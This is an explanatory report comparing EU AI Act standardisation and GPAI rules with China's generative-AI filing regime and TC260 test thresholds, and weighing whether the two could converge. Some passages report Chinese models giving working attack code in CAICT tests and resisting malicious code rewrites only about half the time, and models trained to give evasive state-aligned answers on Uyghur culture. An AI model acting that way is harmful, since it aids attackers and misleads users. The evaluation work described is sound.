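# How EU AI Act standards and Chinese AI rules compare and whether they could converge

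## How the EU and China turn AI law into technical requirements

The European Union and China both regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through binding law. The EU's main instrument is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. China has no single AI statute. Its main rules for chatbots, image generators and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023.

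The AI Act requires companies to have a quality management system, and the Interim Measures require a security assessment, but neither gives enough detail for a company to know what to write down, what to test or what score is good enough. In the EU, that detail comes from codes of practice and from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. In China, it comes from national standards, which companies use to prepare a filing with the CAC before they launch.

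Comparing the two systems, or judging whether they could converge, requires examining these documents. Some analysts expect the systems to stay different because the two governments want different things from AI rules. Others expect Chinese companies to adopt EU rules so they can sell in Europe. Still others see room for agreement only on the safety of the most advanced models and the labelling of AI-generated content.

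### The AI Act and its timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act*. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Most of the Act's technical duties apply to the next level, high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit. Limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, are mainly subject to transparency duties, and all other systems have no specific duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products.

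An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit or education, or it can be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I.

Eight of the nine bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, was added later and has applied since 2 December 2026. The duties for GPAI models began on 2 August 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin that same day, but the EU changed the dates a few weeks earlier. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),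 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because national authorities were not ready and the standards were late.

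### One requirement, from Article 17 to the Official Journal

The quality management standard is the only one so far to have completed the European standard-setting process, so it is the best example of how that process works.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a firm selling software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The article lists these topics, but the law doesn't specify how thorough a test procedure has to be or who in the firm must sign it.

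The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It first asked in May 2023 and replaced that request two years later, once the Act had its final wording. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Quality management is the ninth, and the standard must cover every element of Article 17. Each standard must also include an "Annex Z", a table that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and shows any requirements they don't cover.

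JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to catch problems early, but they do not write the text, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on standardisation. An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's requirements, so JTC 21 wrote a new one.

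A finished draft goes to the national members for comment (the "Enquiry") and normally to a formal vote. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, to 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month as the first standard supporting the Act.

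At that point the standard had no special legal force. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard in the full sense only when the Commission has checked it against the law and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) described that step as expected later in the year. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published the reference on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

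Since that day, a provider that follows EN 18286 has had a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes it meets the requirements the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. A provider may design its own quality management system instead, but then it must show that the system meets Article 17. The presumption covers only the clauses matched in Annex Z, so following the standard does not show that the applicant-ranking software is accurate or that a human can overrule it. Because the high-risk duties are a year away, no authority has yet had occasion to challenge a provider that relies on the presumption.

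### The standards that are still missing

The other nine areas have no cited standard. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. They also missed the new request's deadline of 31 August 2025, which was barely ten weeks after its adoption.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took measures they called exceptional, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the Enquiry on a draft went well, the two bodies would skip the formal vote and publish it, leaving the comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

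That looks optimistic now. The texts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets and conformity assessment were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, counted one harmonised standard and described the rest as under development. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

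The speed of standard-setting has also drawn attention to how open it is. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Comparison with China is difficult because the only European standard in force covers how a company organises itself. The standards on how well a system must perform are not yet final, and even these may set few fixed pass marks. On accuracy, the European Commission asked for rules under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels, with ready-made metrics for certain systems only where there is a good reason for them. This is reasonable, since a ranking tool and a tumour detector can hardly share one threshold, but it means that European standards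 will often prescribe a method where Chinese standards prescribe a number.

### General-purpose models take a different route

The Commission points providers of the models behind products like ChatGPT to the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, and has not requested any standards for these models. Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with companies and civil society, and it came out on 10 July 2025.

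The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides the code into three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers the policy each provider needs to comply with EU copyright law. Both help providers of general-purpose AI models meet their duties under Article 53 of the Act. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

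The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, and a company that signs and follows it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the company does not get a presumption of conformity, which European Parliament Research states only harmonised standards provide. In a dispute with the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises GPAI models, a signatory therefore has a strong argument that it complies, but the burden of proof is not reversed.

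Supervision happens mostly while the model is already in use. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies were selling their models in Europe throughout.

### China's Interim Measures and the filing

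China's rules place their main check before launch. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use as long as the public has no access. The Measures apply whatever the service's purpose, so they cover both a recipe chatbot and a legal advice chatbot, whereas the EU's strictest rules depend on what a system is for.

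Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from generating material that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Providers must take steps against discrimination and must respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation. Article 9 holds them responsible, as producers of online content, for what their models generate. If illegal content appears after launch, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report it to the authorities.

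Article 17 of China's Measures (unrelated to Article 17 of the AI Act) requires any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing before launch. The phrase comes from older internet rules and in practice covers nearly any chatbot open to the public.

The provider applies to the cyberspace office of its province. The file contains an application form, the security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the service, then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC accepts it, the service gets a filing number and a place on a public list. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register with the provincial office and display the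 model's name and filing number. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the full filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

### What the Chinese standard asks a provider to test

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the technical content of the assessment. Its first text for this purpose was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024 that also introduced a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain behind a model. China then published a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the standard's drafters worked from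 the 2024 document. CSET also points out that the Chinese word *anquan* in the title means both "safety" and "security". English versions differ on which to use, so an English reader can easily mistake a rule about political content for one about hacking, or the reverse.

TC260-003 is a checklist with numbers in it. Its annex names 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values (8 risks)
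- discrimination (9)
- commercial wrongs such as the theft of trade secrets (5)
- infringements of other people's rights, privacy and reputation included (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

The provider must build its own test material for these risks, including a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and another of at least 500 that it should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, its history or a person's health.

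From this material the provider draws random samples, and each sample has a pass mark:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark in TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
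| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

A model that refused every political question would score well on the fourth test but fail the fifth, so developers cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. Providers also may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful.

These thresholds come from the 2024 document, but providers filing today use the 2025 standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). Its requirements for training data, models and safety measures fill about five pages. The assessment methods, which had their own chapter in TC260-003, are now in an annex of about thirteen pages. Both that annex and the list of risks are labelled "informative", which in a standard means guidance.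 The letters GB/T also mark a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one, so on paper the Chinese standard is as voluntary as EN 18286. However, a European firm can ignore EN 18286 and keep selling, though it will have more to prove later, while a Chinese firm needs officials to accept its assessment before it can open its service to the public. Few Chinese applicants will therefore want to use a different method and have to justify it to those officials.

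### The same chatbot in both markets

Suppose a company has trained its own large model and wants to offer a general chatbot to the public in Germany and in China.

In Germany the chatbot is a limited-risk system. The company must tell users that they are dealing with a machine and mark generated content as AI-generated, but it does not have to file an application. For the underlying model, it must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it has also signed the Code's safety chapter, it must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. In either case, it can release the model without waiting for a response.

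In China the company prepares the file described above, runs the tests, and has the responsible managers sign the report, but it then has to wait.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Papers handed over | None for the chatbot; a notification and, for signatories of the safety chapter, a risk report for a model with systemic risk | Application form, assessment report, user agreement, labelling rules, keyword list, test questions |
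| Recipient | AI Office | Provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC |
| Main official check | After launch, through information requests, evaluations and fines | Before launch, with continuing duties afterwards |
| What counts as passing | No exam; the company must be able to show compliance when an authority asks | Test results above the pass marks, and acceptance by the CAC |

If the company sold the same chatbot in Germany as a tool for ranking job applicants, that version would be high-risk from December 2027. The provider would have to complete a conformity assessment before sale and enter the system in an EU database. In most Annex III cases, the provider can do the assessment itself, without an outside body. EN 18286 would help with the quality management requirements. In China, the new purpose would not by itself move the chatbot into a stricter class under the Interim Measures.

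### Convergence and interoperability

People who ask whether the EU and Chinese systems could come together often mean either convergence or interoperability. The systems would converge if their requirements became similar in substance, for example if the EU introduced fixed refusal rates for chatbots, or if China dropped its filing requirement and relied on checks after launch. Interoperability requires only that evidence produced for one regime can be used in the other, even if the rules still differ.

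The chatbot company could use some of its existing material in both the EU and China. Both require it to account for the origin of its training data, so one set of records could support the European documentation and the Chinese assessment. The AI Office would have no use for the company's results on subversion and the national image, because it has no such requirement to check.

The EU and China could also converge without becoming interoperable. They could adopt the same test with the same pass mark, and each could still require that its own laboratories run it. Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies from outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the Union. China would need such an agreement for its laboratories to qualify, but neither side would have to change its rules on what an AI system may do.

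## The case that the two systems will stay apart

The main reason to expect EU and Chinese AI regulation to stay different is the rules on what an AI system may say or do. Scholars who expect this think the two governments regulate AI to protect different things, so more detailed standards on each side would only make the difference more explicit.

### Bradford's three models

The best-known version of the argument is Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023). Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, treats the United States, China and the EU as rival powers, each with its own model for governing the digital economy.

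| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Market-driven | State-driven | Rights-driven |
| What it protects first | Free speech, a free internet and incentives to innovate | Technological strength, social stability and the Communist Party's control | Fundamental rights, democracy and a fair market |
| What it exports | The power of its technology companies | Digital infrastructure, such as 5G networks and data centres | Regulation |
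| What critics say | It neglects privacy and lets disinformation spread | It censors and spies on citizens | It slows innovation |

The EU and China both give the state strong power over technology companies, but Bradford argues that this power serves different interests in each. EU law aims to strengthen citizens against both companies and the state. In China, the government let technology companies grow under light rules, and in return they monitored and controlled their users on the Party's behalf. When the government decided that Alibaba and Tencent had grown too powerful, it used antitrust law against them.

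In Bradford's account, all three models give some weight to markets, the state and individual rights, but when these conflict, each government tends to favor the one its model is based on. If that is right, the EU and China could agree on many things, such as how to document training data, and still clash over any rule that protects individuals from the state or shields the state from criticism.

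In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2023) of Tech Policy Press, Bradford said that governments fight a "horizontal" battle with each other over whose model spreads and a "vertical" one with their own technology companies, and that democracies could lose either. China can pass rules and enforce them when the Party wants to, whereas the US Congress rarely legislates on technology and the EU enforces its laws poorly. Bradford thought the democracies would probably need the United States to move closer to the European model. In 2025 the Trump administration instead set out to remove rules that it believed were slowing AI development.

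Companies are caught in the middle. In an interview with Mercy Kuo (2023) of The Diplomat, Bradford gives the example of Google, which accepted Chinese censorship to run its search engine in China. Its American customers, employees and shareholders revolted, and it eventually withdrew the search engine.

### What the two laws protect

The texts of the laws support Bradford's contrast. Article 1 of the AI Act promises a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, which include privacy, equal treatment and free expression. The Act also protects people against public authorities. Perugini points out in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that the high-risk rules cover law enforcement and border control. Once those rules apply, most public bodies will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. But the Act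 leaves a large gap by exempting systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

China's Interim Measures protect individuals too, but they put core socialist values first and bar content said to threaten state power or national unity. They cover only services open to the public, so they do not limit how police use their own internal systems.

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, writes that in practice China's content rules require developers to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and build filters that block prohibited answers. Older national security and cybersecurity laws add criminal penalties for speech that the state sees as a threat to the Party's hold on power.

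### A question about Uyghur culture

In 2025 the China Media Project, a research group, asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in the far west of China. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programme and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives.

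A set of sample test questions sold as a supplement to the Chinese safety standard places Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity", one of the political risks that providers must test for. A body with a key role in drafting the standard helped write the samples, but they are not part of the standard, so companies might grade the same answer on this topic differently.

If a chatbot answered with a list of independent programmes, including some run by Uyghur exiles, nothing in the EU AI Act would prohibit the answer, but a tester in China who followed the sample questions would mark it as unacceptable. One such answer would not make the application fail, since the 2024 pass mark was 90%, but the company would have good reason to train the model not to give it.

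The reverse case is less clear-cut, because a company could satisfy both laws with DeepSeek's censored answer. That answer should do well in a Chinese test, since it is not an outright refusal and contains nothing the authorities would dislike. It is also legal in the EU, where the AI Act does not require a chatbot to be informative or politically neutral. However, the company's European customers would get a worse product.

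That would change if someone used the same model to build a high-risk system, such as a tool that helps officials examine asylum claims. The provider would have to show that it had checked the data for bias and that the tool was accurate. It would struggle to show either if the model treated a Uyghur applicant's account of cultural repression as separatism.

### What Chinese and foreign benchmarks test

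The same division shows up in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare models. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar methods but concentrate on different subjects, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Foreign benchmarks emphasise malicious intentions and the risks of the most advanced models, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. The newsletter does not say how many benchmarks CAICT compared, so the size of the difference is unclear.

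CAICT's later report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", 2026), describes a benchmark from China's AI industry alliance that tests content safety, data security and ethics. It also describes the different approach of METR, an American evaluation group, which tests whether a model has become capable enough to cause severe harm. CAICT adds that results from different institutions are hard to compare because testers have no agreed benchmark system.

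The split is only partial, because CAICT also tests for hacking, which concerns Western evaluators too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

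These results would interest a European regulator far more than a score on socialist values would. But they carry less weight in China than the political tests, because companies can choose whether to register for CAICT's 2026 round, while they cannot launch a public chatbot without completing the CAC's filing process.

### Overlap in aims

Several comparisons find more common ground than Bradford's models suggest. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) compared the principles of a Chinese government committee with those of the EU's expert group and found that both promoted fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency. *Preparing for compliance*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that both sides built their AI rules on existing law, including data protection law. *Convergence despite differences* (Jelinek,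 2024), published in the Chinese state weekly Beijing Review, describes the EU, the United States and China as all moving towards risk-based regulation.

Shared principles are weak evidence of convergence, because governments can endorse the same words and act very differently. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds genuine concern for AI ethics in China, but also the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

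*Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) makes a more careful case. It compares what each strategy aims for, how it promotes AI and whom it is meant to benefit. It describes the aims much as Bradford does: China puts innovation first, with a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", and the EU wants ethical outcomes through fundamental rights. But it also recommends changes that each side could make by learning from the other. If the paper is right, different aims make it harder to copy a whole system but do not prevent either side from borrowing parts of it.

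### How fixed is the Chinese model?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies how China regulates technology companies, raises a more serious problem for the structural view. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that the Interim Measures do little to protect the Chinese public and mainly signal to industry that the government wants AI to grow. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to impose strict rules. American limits on chip exports and a weak economy have made it more reluctant.

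Chinese policy also swings between lax and strict. The government quickly cracked down on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, then eased off when the economy slumped in 2023. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's view that regulation goes from lax to suddenly strict and back to lax. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, likewise divides Chinese AI policy into phases, beginning with heavy investment and minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020. It also finds that global debates about AI increasingly influence Chinese rules. China could therefore move towards European practice, or away from it, within a few years.

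Zhang agrees with Bradford more on political speech than the argument about growth suggests. Zhang says the main driver of China's early AI rules was the fear of losing control over public discussion. In April 2018, the news app Toutiao was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed the recommendation algorithm, and the authorities made the company add human oversight to bring content into line with socialist values. The authorities made this demand years before ChatGPT, and it has outlasted both the crackdown and the easing that followed.

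### The AI law China has not passed

China could still change the structure of its rules by adopting a single AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, sees an advantage in working without one. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang credits China with rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems.

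Other Chinese scholars disagree, and two groups have written model AI laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one group. Its first version of the law, from 2023, would have required a permit for AI products and services on a "negative list" and only a filing for the rest. This resembles the AI Act's division by risk. In a later essay, summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhou calls the present rules fragmented and poorly coordinated. Zhou wants a law that covers an AI system from design to retirement and stops AI from unduly expanding the power of public and private bodies.

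That last aim is close to the AI Act's concern with public authorities, which counts against the view that such ideas have no place in Chinese law. But the model laws have no legal force, and Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. A new structure would not necessarily remove the political content rules either.

### What the three models miss

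Bradford's models explain why the Chinese list of risks begins with core socialist values and why the AI Act applies to the police. They explain less well when governments act on their principles. The EU, the rights-driven power in these models, has postponed its high-risk rules, including those for law enforcement and border control.

European critics interpret the delay in opposite ways. Tech Policy Press' *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda* (2026) accuses the Commission of steadily dismantling a framework centred on rights. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considers the Act excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. So far the second description fits the law better, because the high-risk duties remain in the Act and the list of banned practices has grown. Still, the delay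 shows that the EU is willing to postpone protecting rights that its law formally puts first.

Huq (2025), in a review for the University of Chicago Law Review, questions whether the contest over technology is a "three empires" problem and re-examines the assumption that ideas drive how states behave. The EU's delay gives his doubts some support, since the timetable depended more on unfinished standards and worries about competitiveness than on any theory of rights.

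### Can the political rules be separated from the rest?

The Chinese regime would look much more familiar to a European regulator without its political rules. Only eight of the 31 risks on the Chinese list concern core socialist values, and a company could in principle show a European evaluator only its results on the other 23. China also proposed shared platforms for "mutually recognized AI safety testing" in its 2025 action plan on global AI governance, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*.

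Those who doubt that China's technical AI rules can be separated from its political ones point first to the filing required before a model launches. A single assessment covers both kinds of risk, so a model that does well on privacy but fails on politics does not launch. The China Media Project places the regulator in charge directly under the Party's propaganda department.

Their second argument is that political control is built into the models themselves. The China Media Project put its Uyghur question to DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the answer. Wang cites a Ugandan chatbot, built by further training an Alibaba model, that repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some foreign companies have tried to remove the political bias from DeepSeek's models, but Wang reports that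 they sometimes failed.

China's Interim Measures apply only to services in mainland China, so they do not force a Chinese company to export the censored version of its model. A company could train a separate model for Europe. It is much less certain that one would pay for this when the AI Act does not require it, or that Beijing would tolerate a Chinese model that answered questions about the Uyghurs freely abroad.

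## The case that access to the European market will bring Chinese providers under EU rules

A Chinese company that wants European customers may comply with the AI Act even if it doesn't share the EU's values. If making separate versions of a product costs too much, the company may follow EU rules everywhere. Trade could then bring the two systems closer even if the governments still disagree.

### The Brussels Effect

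Anu Bradford, the author of *Digital Empires*, named this mechanism the "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and made it the subject of a 2020 book. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to its customers worldwide, although no other government had told it to. Bradford argues that EU rules spread like this under five conditions:

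1. The EU market is so large that companies do not want to leave it.
2. The EU has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is usually legal in other countries too.
4. The rules attach to something that cannot move away, such as consumers. A company can move its headquarters, but it can't move its European customers.
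5. One version for the whole world is cheaper or easier to make than a separate one for Europe.

The strictness condition fits China poorly. A chatbot that meets every EU rule still needs a filing with the CAC and has to pass the political tests, so a Chinese company cannot rely on EU compliance alone to sell it at home.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a "de facto" effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad, from a "de jure" effect, in which foreign governments copy those rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the planned AI Act, and that the de facto effect was most likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They were writing before ChatGPT, about a proposal that had no chapter on general-purpose models. The high-risk duties have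 not yet begun, so the part of their forecast they were most confident about is still untested.

### When the Act applies to a Chinese company

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by ETO Agora, a database of AI laws, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. A firm in Shenzhen that ranks job applicants for a German employer therefore falls under the Act even if its software runs only in China.

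The European Commission interprets placing a model on the EU market very broadly. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list paid access through a programming interface (API), a chatbot on a website, a mobile app and an upload to a public repository as examples. If a developer in Hangzhou uploads its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer rather than the repository's owner becomes a provider in the EU once Europeans can download them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

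A non-EU provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting its model on the market there. Under Article 54, in the text published by the German consultancy DATUREX, the AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

However, most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and open-source models get an exemption. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 53* with its *General FAQ* on model providers.

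| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
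| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity under Article 55 | Does not apply | Required |

The exemption depends on the licence, which must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. A clause requiring companies with many users to get a separate licence disqualifies the model. A developer may still sell optional services alongside the free weights. DeepSeek releases weights under the permissive MIT licence and charges for its API, which therefore looks compatible with the exemption.

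### The compute threshold

Most of what a Chinese open-weight developer owes the EU depends on whether its model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

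DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, is one of the most recent Chinese models for which the developer has published both figures. DeepSeek's technical report gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens, so the estimate is at least 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 94% of the threshold.

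That estimate is too close to the threshold for outsiders to tell whether V4-Pro exceeds it, because the formula covers only the main training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek must also count later fine-tuning and the computing it used to generate private synthetic data, including data it discarded. An extra 6% would put V4-Pro over the threshold, and DeepSeek would then lose the open-source exemption and have to notify the Commission. DeepSeek has more time for V3 in any case, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

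The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a model reaches the threshold. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”* ("The EU's 'Conditional Need'", 2026), the Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying equates the threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters. But a model of that size that used all its parameters for every token would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. DeepSeek's models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Putting V3's total of 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, far over the threshold, but this would include operations that DeepSeek's chips never performed. The guidelines use total parameters in their version of the formula, but they give it for "dense" models, in which all parameters are active.

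Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A developer can train a new model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation, without having to count the compute used to train the stronger model. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include size, the number of users and the quality of the training data. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

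DeepSeek prompted the Commission early on to think about models that reach frontier capabilities with less compute. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown this was possible, and pointed to the Commission's power to designate models as posing systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk.

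### When a European company uses the weights

The Commission's guidelines in most cases leave the duties for a Chinese model with its developer, even after a European company has downloaded the model, though that company may seem easier for a regulator to pursue.

| What the European company does | Who answers for the model |
|---|---|
| Builds a product on the unchanged model | The Chinese developer; the European company answers for its product |
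| Fine-tunes it with up to a third of the original training compute | The Chinese developer |
| Fine-tunes it with more than a third | The European company, for its changes |
| Puts it in a product although the developer has clearly excluded the EU | The European company |

Using a third of DeepSeek-V3's original compute would mean training it on about five trillion more tokens, which very few European companies would attempt. But if a developer has published too little for anyone to estimate the original compute, the limit for a model without systemic risk drops to a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, over thirty times less than the limit for V3. This can leave the developer's European customers with more legal work.

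A European cloud company that runs a model's unchanged weights for its customers is probably not the model's provider, because the developer has already put the model on the market. However, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

A developer can also use its licence to stay out of Europe. The licence for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from 2024, does not apply in the EU. Tencent gave up potential European users, which is the opposite of what Bradford's theory predicts for such a large market.

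### Which companies have signed the codes

If the European market had a strong pull on Chinese developers, we might expect some to sign the EU's voluntary codes. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the GPAI Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were not on the list.

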